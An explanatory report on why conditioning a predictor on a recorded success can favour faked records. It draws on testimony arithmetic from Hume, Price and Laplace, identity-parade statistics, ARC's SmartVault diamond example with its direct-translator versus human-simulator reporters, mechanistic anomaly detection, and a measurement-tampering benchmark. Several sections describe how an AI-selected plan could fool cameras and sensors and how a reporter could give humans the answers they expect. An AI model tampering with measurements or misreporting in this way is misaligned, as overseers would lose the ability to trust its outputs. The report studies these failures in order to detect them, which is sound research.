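# Why conditioning a predictor on recorded success can select for faked records

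## What conditioning a predictor on recorded success means

A predictor is a model trained to estimate which observations are likely, given other observations. Weather models are predictors, as are language models, which continue a text, and video models, which continue a clip. Users often want to see how a good outcome would come about, so they supply a record of that outcome as a premise, such as the title page of a paper that announces a cure or a final video frame in which a robot has washed all the dishes. The predictor then has to infer what most probably led to that record. The success could be real, or someone could have invented the paper or tampered with the camera, and if real success is improbable enough, fakery can become the more likely explanation.

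Writers on testimony long ago applied this arithmetic to witnesses of improbable events, but its use in AI research is recent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and warns that some futures look excellent on camera but are disastrous in fact. The standard example is a camera watching a diamond in a vault. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to large language models.

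### Records and the process that makes them

A record is anything observed that stands in for an event, such as a camera frame, a document, a test result or a score. The recording process is everything between the world and the record. For a photograph, this means the lens, the wiring and anyone with access to either. For a language model, it runs from how information reaches the internet, through the programs that scrape and filter web pages, to the step that cuts the text into the units used in training. Hubinger and colleagues call all of this the model's "camera".

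The simplest formal predictor has a joint probability distribution over a sequence of observations X₁, X₂, and so on. After the first t observations, it gives the probability of the next one, P(Xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), where the bar means "given". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the predictor takes a question and a context and estimates the probability that the answer is "yes", given that context and its whole training set.

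On either definition, an accurate predictor must model the recording process as well as the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. A system rewarded for being right about the weather should now disregard the reading and rely on how windy the place usually is, or on what the other instruments suggest, whereas a system rewarded for predicting the report should forecast "no wind" even in a gale. Both systems need to represent the gauge and the wind separately. Hubinger and colleagues add that almost any part of the world could later affect the camera, so a good predictor must model more than what the camera usually shows.

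A competent predictor will assign some probability to records being wrong, because a predictor that didn't account for jammed gauges would make worse predictions. In the rest of this report, a faked record is one that shows success when there was none, whether through tampering, fabrication or misreporting. If calm weather is the success in question, a jammed gauge that wrongly shows calm produces a faked record, even though nobody meant to deceive. Honest success means that the outcome happened and the record reports it correctly.

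### Observing a success and bringing one about

Conditioning means asking how likely one thing is, given that another has been observed. Someone who finds the pavement wet in the morning will usually conclude that it rained in the night, inferring an earlier event from a later observation. If a street-cleaning lorry also goes round the town before dawn, the wet pavement has two possible causes, and which is more likely depends on the season. Rain is the better guess in November, but after six weeks of drought the lorry is the better guess, provided it has kept to its usual rounds.

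Emptying a bucket over the same pavement also makes it wet, but the person doing it learns nothing about the weather. This is an intervention, in which we set one variable and work out what follows without changing our beliefs about that variable's causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that observing a value gives us information about its causes and their other effects, whereas an intervention overrides the causes that normally fix the value. In *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, Hausman (2010) distinguishes conditioning, which takes the probability distribution as given, from intervening, which changes it.

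Backward inference works for imagined future observations too. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor conditioned on somebody finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow should infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday. This makes conditioning useful, because a user can specify an outcome and let the predictor fill in plausible events leading up to it.

The user cannot, however, specify facts about the world directly. A prompt or a camera frame is an *observation conditional*, a condition on records rather than on the world. A user can supply the condition "a paper appears with five referees' signatures", but can supply "five referees checked the proof and found it sound" only to the extent that observable things imply it. Adding detail narrows the possibilities, but the condition still applies only to records. For instance, if training data included the web address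 of every page, a user could ask for an article at a reputable address, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the address is itself an observation, which someone could fake or mislabel.

Typing in a success record is an action, but the predictor treats the record as an observation, and therefore as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong with a small example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from the games of an expert who knows which box has the prize and always opens it, so the model correctly learns that the chance of a prize, given the expert's choice, is 1. Now the model has to choose without the expert's information. It picks a box at random, conditions on its own pick as though an expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked.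 The correct probability is ½, which the model arrives at if it treats its choice as an intervention.

Ortega and colleagues extend the point to goals. In goal-conditioned planning, a program conditions on the desired final state and then takes the actions that the model predicts. They argue that choosing the goal is also an action, so conditioning on it yields false information about the hidden state of the task. Much the same happens when a user asks for a recorded cure. Wanting a cure is no evidence about the disease, but the predictor's estimates shift towards whatever would make a recorded cure likely. Part of that shift may be what the user wanted, such as towards an exceptionally good laboratory, but part of it is towards fraud.

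Intervening on the record instead of conditioning on it would not help the user. An intervention cuts the record off from its causes, just as pouring a bucket of water on the pavement makes its wetness independent of the weather. The predictor would then describe an ordinary world, in which the disease is as hard to cure as ever, with a record of success added. The user would need to intervene on the success itself, but has no direct access to that variable.

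### The formula

Four probabilities settle how much of the shift goes towards fakery. Let f be the prior chance that the record is a fake, and q the chance that a faked record shows exactly this success. Let s be the prior chance of real success, and r the chance that real success leaves exactly this record. Fakery then produces the record with probability fq, and real success produces it with probability sr. By definition the two exclude each other, and an honestly recorded failure does not produce a success record at all. The faked share is therefore

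P(fake | success record) = fq / (fq + sr).

Suppose that f is 1% and that q and r are both 1, so every fake and every real success leaves this exact record. The table shows the results for 100,000 imagined cases at three values of s.

| Chance of real success (s) | Real successes | Faked records | Faked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 1,000 | about 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | about 91% |

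The number of faked records is the same in every row, but the real successes that outnumber them at the top of the table have mostly disappeared by the bottom. The odds of a fake against an honest success are fq to sr, so each tenfold fall in s multiplies them by ten. Fakery becomes the more likely explanation for a recorded success once sr drops below fq.

Writing under their forum names, james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, made nearly the same calculation for one special kind of fakery. They assume that the world may contain what can be called a manipulator, a hypothetical AI agent that arranges for the records to match whatever the user will ask for. If a condition would come about naturally with probability x, and a manipulator would bring it about with probability close to 1, then observing it multiplies the odds of a manipulator by 1/x.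 The formulas in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* give the chance of a natural world as nx / (nx + 1 − n), where n is the prior chance that no manipulator exists. With s written for nx and f for 1 − n, this is the honest share in the case where q and r equal 1. (A possible manipulator also sets a lower bound on how improbable a condition can safely be.)

Everything in the table depends on fq staying constant as s falls, but fq could change for several reasons. One is that f, the prior chance of fakery, may vary with the difficulty of the task. If hardly anyone forges results that nobody would believe, f falls along with s, and a tenfold drop in both leaves the faked share unchanged. It is at least as easy to imagine f rising as s falls, since people have more reason to cheat at a task when they rarely succeed honestly.

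The table sets q at its maximum of 1. In a comment on the 2022 post, Adam Jermyn pointed out that the result depends heavily on this assumption. A manipulator that has to guess the user's condition, and guesses right only with probability p, gains a factor of p/x instead of 1/x, and p/x could well be less than 1. In the bottom row of the table, lowering q from 1 to 10% reduces the faked share from 91% to 50%. q also matters for a witness who could have told many different lies and happened to tell this one.

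A low r raises the faked share. Real successes often go unfilmed or unpublished, or are recorded in a different form from the one the user described. If only half of them leave the specified record, the faked share in the middle row rises from 50% to 67%. Adding detail to a condition tends to lower both q and r, so its effect depends on the ratio between them. A detail that a faker would find hard to guess or produce lowers q more than r, which favours honest success. The faked share rises if the detail is one that fakers habitually include and real successes often lack.

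All four numbers are the predictor's own estimates. A user may think a success is quite likely when the predictor gives it almost no probability. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such disagreements could be dangerous, because the user may impose an extreme condition while thinking it modest. The formula also assumes that the model's outputs behave like conditional probabilities over states of the world. Hubinger and colleagues describe the predictor as using a network of hidden states to infer the most likely causes of an observation, but they offer this as a conceptual model and list other descriptions that might fit a language model, including "a loose collection of heuristics". Such a model might continue a success record in the style of other success records without inferring anything about where the record came from.

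The faked share is also not obvious from the output. When q and r are 1, the user's record looks the same whether it came from a success or a fake. The difference is in what the predictor adds, such as the body of the paper, the earlier frames of the video, or the plan that supposedly led to the result. If the predictor samples from its probabilities, about nine in ten continuations for the bottom row of the table come from a world in which the success never happened. If it reports only the most likely explanation, that explanation switches from real success to fakery once s falls below f.

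### Possible, likelier, dominant

Three claims about faked records are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The first is that faked records are possible, which is hardly in dispute because it requires only that f and q exceed zero. The second is that they become more likely as success becomes rarer. This follows from the formula as long as fq does not shrink as fast as sr, and one can test it by making success rarer, holding the opportunities for fakery fixed, and examining what the predictor produces. The third is that they dominate in practice. Algebra alone cannot establish this, because it depends on the actual values of f, q, s and r for a given predictor and request.

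The claim about direction can hold even when the claim about size fails. If f is 0.01% instead of 1%, q and r stay at 1, and s falls from 20% to 1%, the faked share rises about twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%, but 99% of the success records are still honest. The claim about possibility needs no further test, but the claims about direction and size do. Cases that can test them include human witnesses, cameras, text predictors, video predictors and programs selected by their scores.

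## Witnesses to improbable events

In the eighteenth century, debate about when to believe surprising reports was mostly about miracles. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. But experience also shows which events are rare. When a usually truthful witness reports something very rare, the two kinds of experience conflict, and the report loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual".

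Hume concluded from this that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more likely that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the man had really risen, and would reject the less likely explanation.

Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. The philosopher of science John Earman includes the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), his study of Hume's essay. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable before the draw, yet even an ordinary report of it convinces us. A strict follower of Hume's maxim would have to reject the report, because false reports are far more common than any given result. Price concluded that improbability "as such"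 does not make testimony less reliable. On his account, if an honest witness has a one-in-ten chance of being deceived, the report gives any event a probability of nine in ten, however unlikely it was beforehand.

Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon facts, such as the birth of triplets. Anyone who rejected all nine because such facts are rarer than newspaper errors would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were always wrong. The argument works if "right two times in three" describes the paper's reports of uncommon facts, but then the conclusion is true by definition, and Price called it "so plainly true as to be trifling". We more often know the chance that a witness reports correctly given what happened, which does not determine what share of the witness's reports are true. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's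 'Of Miracles'*, notes that Price moves from one meaning to the other, and that Price and Hume both assume that a given kind of testimony has the same strength whatever event it reports.

### Laplace's two urns

Two calculations in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, show that this strength varies. Both concern a witness who deceives one time in ten. In the first, an urn holds tickets numbered 1 to 1,000, and the witness announces that number 79 was drawn. In the second, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces that the white ball was drawn. The table converts Laplace's fractions into expected counts for 10,000 draws from each urn.

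| | Tickets, report of "79" | Balls, report of "white" |
|---|---|---|
| Draws in which the event happens | 10 | 10 |
| True reports of it | 9 | 9 |
| Draws in which it does not happen | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Draws among these in which the witness lies | 999 | 999 |
| Lies that name this event | 1 | 999 |
| Chance that the report is true | 9/10 | 9/1008, or about 0.9% |

The two events are equally improbable, and the witness is equally honest about both. The columns differ only in the fraction of lies that produce this exact report. A witness who lies about the ticket has 999 false numbers to choose from and, with no reason to prefer any of them, picks 79 once in 999 times, but a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white". In the formula for the faked share, q is therefore 1/999 for the ticket and 1 for the ball.

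Enlarging the urns widens the gap in credibility between the two reports. With a million tickets, a report that number 79 was drawn is still 90% likely to be true, because true and false reports of 79 become rarer in the same proportion. With a million balls, one of them white, Laplace puts the chance that a report of "white" is false at 999,999/1,000,008.

Price was therefore right about lotteries, but he wrongly said the same of coloured balls. In one example, someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it was black. Price put the odds that the report is true at nine to one. But if the witness mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten, the report is true only one time in twelve. Earman finds the same error using Laplace's numbers, and shows that honest misperception and lying have the same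 effect here.

Hume's maxim works better for the balls than for the tickets. Millican explains that it gives the right answer for a yes/no medical test, where there is only one way to be wrong. He then considers a newspaper that reports a draw with four possible outcomes of very unequal probability, and whose errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Only about a third of the newspaper's errors can produce a false report of a given rare outcome, so such a report becomes credible once the error rate falls below roughly three times the outcome's probability. The maxim would require an error rate below the probability itself. The gap is wider for Laplace's tickets, where a report of number 79 is more likely true than false as long as the witness lies less than half the time, but the maxim would require a witness who lies less than one time in 1,000.

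In Earman's view, whether a miracle resembles the ticket or the ball depends on what else could have happened. If the only alternative to a man walking across a lake is an empty lake, a false report has one form, as with the balls. If the alternatives include a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires, there are several scenes a witness might misreport, and the case is closer to the lottery.

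### Lies that someone has a reason to tell

The ticket calculation assumes that a liar has no favourite number. Laplace next supposed that the witness has staked money on 79 and, when lying, names it one time in nine. The chance that the report is true then falls from 90% to 7.5%. The stake also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth when 79 comes up, but even if it guaranteed the truth in that case, the chance would rise only to about 8.3%. A much weaker preference is enough to make the report more likely false than true. With the original nine-in-ten honesty, this happens once a liar names 79 more than one time in 111.

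Price had made this point earlier, without the arithmetic. People who hear that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery believe it at once, but they hesitate over number 1, which was no less likely to come up, because someone inventing a result to cause a stir would be more likely to choose number 1. In another of Price's examples, a group of friends bet that a certain number will be drawn first. A person who knows of the bet and reports that number will be doubted, but a stranger who has never heard of the bet will be believed, because the stranger has no reason to name that number except that it was drawn.

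Laplace's most extreme case is a witness who announces that the highest number in the urn was drawn and has a great interest in saying so. Suppose half of this witness's lies name the highest number. The chance that the announcement is true is then less than 1/(1 + Ne/2), where N is the number of tickets and e is the chance that the witness lies. With e at one in ten, this is below 2% for 1,000 tickets and below 0.002% for a million. Each added ticket makes the true event less likely without making the lie less likely. Recorded successes are often of this kind, since a cure or a proof is what a forger would want to show.

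For any witness who sometimes errs or lies, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. Earman distinguishes this from the claim that some possible stories are too improbable for any witness to make credible, though Hume's readers may confuse the two. The second claim is false for any story with a nonzero probability, because a witness with a low enough error rate could make such a story credible. Hume could answer that no actual religious enthusiast is that reliable, but that claim needs evidence about people.

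### When witnesses agree

A second witness can make a report more credible, as a more reliable witness would. Laplace considers a draw from an urn of 100 numbers, after which two witnesses both announce number 2. One tells the truth nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they haven't consulted each other, both can be lying only if each picked number 2 by chance, so the probability that it was drawn is 2079/2080.

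Laplace assumes that the two witnesses have no "secret agreement", but does not calculate what happens if they have one. Suppose that whenever both lie, they agree beforehand on one false number, chosen at random. For both to report number 2 falsely, only one random choice has to land on it instead of two, and the probability that it was drawn drops to 21/22. If they always agree on number 2 when it has not been drawn, the probability drops to 17.5%.

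Several independent witnesses can also make a white ball probable. Each is nine times as likely to say "white" if the ball is white as if it is black, so each who says "white" multiplies the odds by nine, starting from 1 to 999. Three agreeing witnesses bring the probability to about 42%, and four to about 87%. Charles Babbage used this kind of reasoning against Hume in 1838. Earman proves a version of it for witnesses who are independent, equally reliable, and more likely to report the event when it happens than when it does not. If enough of them report the event, they bring any nonzero probability as close to 1 as desired, even if each tells the truth no more than half the time.

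Hume accepted agreement among witnesses as sufficient evidence for one imaginary event but not for another. If writers in all languages and travellers from every country agreed that the earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600, Hume thought philosophers should believe it. But if all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, Hume would conclude that the death was faked. One deception at court could explain all the histories. Earman gives a similar reason for doubting people who say that aliens abducted them. Many draw similar pictures of their captors, which Earman takes as evidence that they have seen the same media stories.

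Several reports by one person can also share a cause. The philosopher Robert Fogelin used the example of Henry, who tells one tall tale after another about meeting celebrities, to argue that low prior probability alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, answers that Henry loses credibility largely because he tells several tales, about events that would have had to happen independently. Suppose that each meeting has a one-in-ten chance of having happened, and that one person in a thousand habitually invents such tales. A single tale is then about 99% likely to be true. Three tales are as likely to come from an inventor as from an honest person, and four are ten times as likely to come from an inventor. The odds shift because each additional tale requires another coincidence if Henry is honest, while a single habit of invention would explain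 all of them.

### Too many identifications

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly this kind of shared cause can undermine unanimous evidence. Their main example is a police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people. They took two of their numbers from experiments with simulated crimes, where witnesses identified the real culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a line of six a 13.3% chance of being picked.

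The third number is an assumption. A small share of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police give hints. In those parades, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. In both fair and biased parades, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness is called. Bayes' theorem then gives the following chances of guilt when every witness picks the suspect.

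| Witnesses, all agreeing | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three agreeing witnesses and never reaches 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. In a fair parade, all ten witnesses would pick even a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, but in a biased parade they would do so about a third of the time. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence of bias, and because a biased parade provides no evidence about guilt, the probability falls back towards its initial 50% as more witnesses agree.

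To see when one more witness helps, let G be the probability that the suspect is guilty, the parade fair and all the witnesses so far have agreed. Let I be the same for an innocent suspect in a fair parade, and C for an innocent suspect in a biased one. A guilty suspect in a biased parade also contributes C. The odds of guilt are (G + C) to (I + C). Another identification multiplies G by 0.52, I by 0.133 and each C by 0.9, and comparing the new odds with the old shows that they rise only if

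0.387GI + 0.767IC > 0.38GC.

After two or three agreeing witnesses, G is much larger than I, so another agreeing witness raises confidence roughly when C is smaller than I, meaning that an innocent suspect is more likely to have been picked through separate mistakes than through bias. When one parade in 100 is biased, separate mistakes are about twice as likely as bias after two witnesses, so the third witness raises confidence. After three witnesses, bias is about three times as likely as separate mistakes, so the fourth lowers it.

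The numbers for biased parades are less certain than those for fair ones. Gunn and colleagues chose the bias rates for illustration, though they suspect rates below 1% are too optimistic. They also treat bias as all or nothing and assume it affects every witness. Police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others, which would weaken the effect. If witnesses in a biased parade were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as the number of witnesses grew.

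The general idea is much older. Gunn and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. If all 23 found the defendant guilty, they had to acquit. Laplace thought that unanimous judges were very probably right, unless a common passion or prejudice had affected them all.

Agreement does not always lower confidence when a shared fault is possible. It does in the parade because bias produces identifications more reliably than guilt does. Gunn and colleagues also examine a test for prime numbers, in which confidence levels off instead. A prime passes every round, while a composite number, one with smaller factors, has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round. Repeating the test should therefore make a wrong answer as unlikely as anyone wishes. But a computer memory error could make the program accept every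 number, and they estimate the chance of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. After about 21 rounds, a composite is more likely to pass because of this error than by chance. Further rounds then neither raise nor lower confidence, because real primes and the broken program both pass every time.

When fakes are coordinated, a further record, like an added detail in a condition, raises confidence in real success only if a faker is less likely to supply it than real success is. Testimony from a witness whom the conspirators could not reach is an example. If a faker is more likely to supply the record, each addition lowers confidence. Confidence then tends towards zero, rather than towards 50% as in the parade, because the suspect in a biased parade may still be guilty, whereas a faked record never accompanies real success. The same holds for documents that a user adds to a prompt.

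## Cameras watching a diamond in a vault

The main thought experiment in the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues is set in the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, the devices that can lock, move or block things. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they have an AI system operate them.

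The system is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted judgement. People can understand some of the sequences, such as shutting a door on an intruder, but others are so complicated that people can judge them only by the predicted video.

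Suppose one of the complicated sequences lets a thief take the diamond after placing a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal. An accurate predictor will forecast footage of a safe diamond, because that is what the camera will record. The people watching the predicted video will approve, and the search may select this plan over one that stops the thief. Swapping the diamond for a good copy would fool the viewers just as well.

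### Searching for good footage

One simple kind of search has the same result as conditioning on good footage, even though the system never does so. Suppose the system draws a plan at random, has the predictor generate one video of what would follow, and repeats this until a video shows the diamond safe. The plan it stops at is a random draw from the distribution over plans conditioned on good footage. The formula for the faked share therefore applies, where f is the share of random plans that tamper with the camera and s is the share that protect the diamond. If protecting the diamond is hard enough, most plans that pass will tamper with the camera.

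A search that keeps the highest-scoring plan can select tampering far more often than conditioning does. Suppose that one random plan in 1,000 protects the diamond and has a 95% chance of leading to good footage. One in a million tampers with the camera and has a 99.9% chance, and all the others visibly fail. Conditioning on good footage yields a tampering plan only about once in 950 times, because honest plans are much more common. But a search through a million random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one tampering plan, and it will pick one whenever it does. With ten million plans, the chance is above 99.99%.

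The system's actions are also interventions, so they affect only what happens after them, whereas conditioning on good footage changes beliefs about the past as well. On most nights no thief comes, so a likely explanation for good footage is that nobody tried to steal the diamond. Another is that the camera froze the week before. A search over actions can't select for a quiet night or an already broken camera, because the system's actions don't cause either.

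How the search comes up with plans also matters. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the 2021 report, suggests in a later essay, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, that it may be hard to build sensors that a powerful AI can't tamper with, but that it seems much easier to build ones that random actions won't corrupt. A search guided by a model that has learned to propose effective plans loses this protection, because it can reach a tampering plan without first trying millions of others.

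### Adding sensors and holding some back

Installing more sensors, including cameras that watch each other, helps only if a faker is less likely than real success to produce the extra records, as with witnesses. A microphone may pick up the thief behind the screen, but ten more cameras pointed at the pedestal will all show the same counterfeit diamond. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. Sensors that stop the security system's current plans may not stop more sophisticated ones, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from that system.

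The Alignment Research Center later made a stronger case for this remedy, arguing that overseers would only need to judge whether a set of recorded actions and observations could be the result of tampering, without a sensor that reliably detects it. They could then reject anything unnecessarily odd. But a "sensor reading" may just be whatever reaches a dataset in some data centre, and anyone who takes over the data centre can rewrite the readings from every sensor at once, however well each sensor works.

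Another idea is to leave one sensor, such as a hidden microphone, out of the scoring of plans. A plan that hangs a screen in front of the main camera then scores no higher if it also fools the microphone. If fooling the microphone takes any effort that could go into a better screen, the search will favour plans that leave the microphone alone, and the mismatch between the camera and microphone readings will expose the tampering.

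Checking against a held-out sensor works best when that sensor records something different from what the others record. A counterfeit diamond made for the main cameras also fools a hidden camera, even though fooling it did nothing to improve the plan's score. An outside thief, unlike the search that chose the plan, may have good reason to fool all the sensors. The method also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers keep changing the system until the mismatch disappears, they may have found a system that doesn't tamper with the sensors, or one whose tampering happens to fool the held-out sensor as well.

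A predictor could also estimate what sensors would have shown if someone had installed them. The owners could install sensors of random types in random places, train the predictor to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then ask about sensors that don't exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") objects that every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the predictor can tell that no such sensor exists, it may treat the description itself as an observation. The most likely explanation for someone typing it into the dataset is then that "something funny is going on", and the predicted reading may be useless. Even if the predictor correctly models the sensor as installed, it may have to predict a faked reading, because a system that looks for sensors and tampers with them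 would have found this one too.

The owners could instead run a new experiment after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. But the sensors that record it may also be compromised, and an experiment designed by an AI could itself fake evidence of tampering. Treating a room as suspicious only if a short series of steps reveals a problem can make the worst cases look safest. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Then ten steps are enough to reveal 200 steps of tampering, but revealing 2,100 steps takes 200, which is more than it would take to fake a problem in an untouched room. The essay presents all these cases as possible failures and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

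### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues prefer to get the answer from the predictor. To forecast the footage correctly after the screen goes up, the predictor must represent the screen in some way. If the owners could learn from the predictor that the diamond is gone, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. This information about the world, which the predicted video leaves out, is the predictor's latent knowledge.

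To extract it, the owners add a second output, called a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when people can no longer check its answers.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every training question because people judge those scenes correctly. They disagree when a perfect screen fools the camera, because the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator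 scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

Most of the 2021 report is a search for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. The search is structured as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. One logically consistent failure rules out a method, so the game shows which methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail.

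In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then label the scene correctly. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that people could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a colleague watching the video thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this colleague will get the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter passes the training but fails when the AI exploits some property of transistors that no human understands. Having AI assistants teach people more physics might not solve this, because training a predictor might uncover such facts with fewer resources than any process that explains them to people.

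Other rounds try to make the human simulator harder to learn. In one example, the thief's screen rips some time after the theft. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but a human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen rips. The builder therefore penalises reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The breaker responds with a thief who first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so the dishonest answer is available earlier.

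In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods and received 197 proposals. It paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the entries. One family used a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so one could penalise reporters whose answers change suddenly. This may fail if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it says about the world.

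Held-out sensors don't rule out the human simulator either. If people see the extra readings before they label the training scenes, the reporter can learn to predict those readings as well and answer as a person who had seen them would. According to the Alignment Research Center, the reporter need not know exactly which sensors exist, because it can predict readings for any that seem likely.

### The normal reason for good footage

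The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that needs no reporter. It starts from trusted footage in which the diamond appears because it is really there. Researchers look for what in the predictor's internal workings explains why it predicts a pattern of pixels that stays steady over time and matches across camera angles. When the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast, and they flag the case if it doesn't.

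Suppose we explain the diamond's unchanging image by saying that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The original explanation no longer applies. It would fail even for an atom-for-atom copy, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, and the swap is a large, carefully planned one. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a method that checks whether the usual explanation still applies looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary.

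The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center was still working on, and on a way to find explanations in large networks, which may be impossible. A deeper worry is that two mechanisms could be distinct without any efficient way to tell them apart. The Center illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for a different reason. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

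This example also shows how adding a condition can select for fakes. Below 10,000, there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes for every a is prime more than 99% of the time. But if we also require a multiple of 3 that is greater than 3, only 561 is left. An added condition selects mostly false passes when it is rare among primes and common among the composites that pass, just as it selects mostly fakes when it fits few honest successes and many faked ones.

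Mathematicians have since found better primality tests that also work on Carmichael numbers. Training could produce a predictor that works like Fermat's test, and there might be no practical way to find a better one. Neither a reporter nor a researcher examining the network could then distinguish real diamonds from faked footage. The essay gives perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It also notes that no clear counterexample is known.

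### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets of texts, each with several yes/no measurements of some outcome. In the diamond dataset, the text is a short Python program that represents the vault as a list holding an object called Diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code. The program then measures the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and checks whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code sets the shine measurement and the description to what they would be if the diamond were still there.

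The *trusted set* contains simple examples in which the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted set* includes harder examples in which they sometimes don't. When every measurement is positive, Roger and colleagues call the example a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't. The faked share in the table is the proportion of fakes among the untrusted training examples whose measurements are all positive. The benchmark tests whether one can use the predictor to pick out the fakes. It can't be used to measure whether predictors tend to favour fakes, because the faked share results from how the researchers built the datasets.

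| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Faked share | Score for predicting all-positive measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed description | 20% | 0.93 |
| Stories | An AI character meets its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 45% | 0.91 |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 9% | 0.75 |
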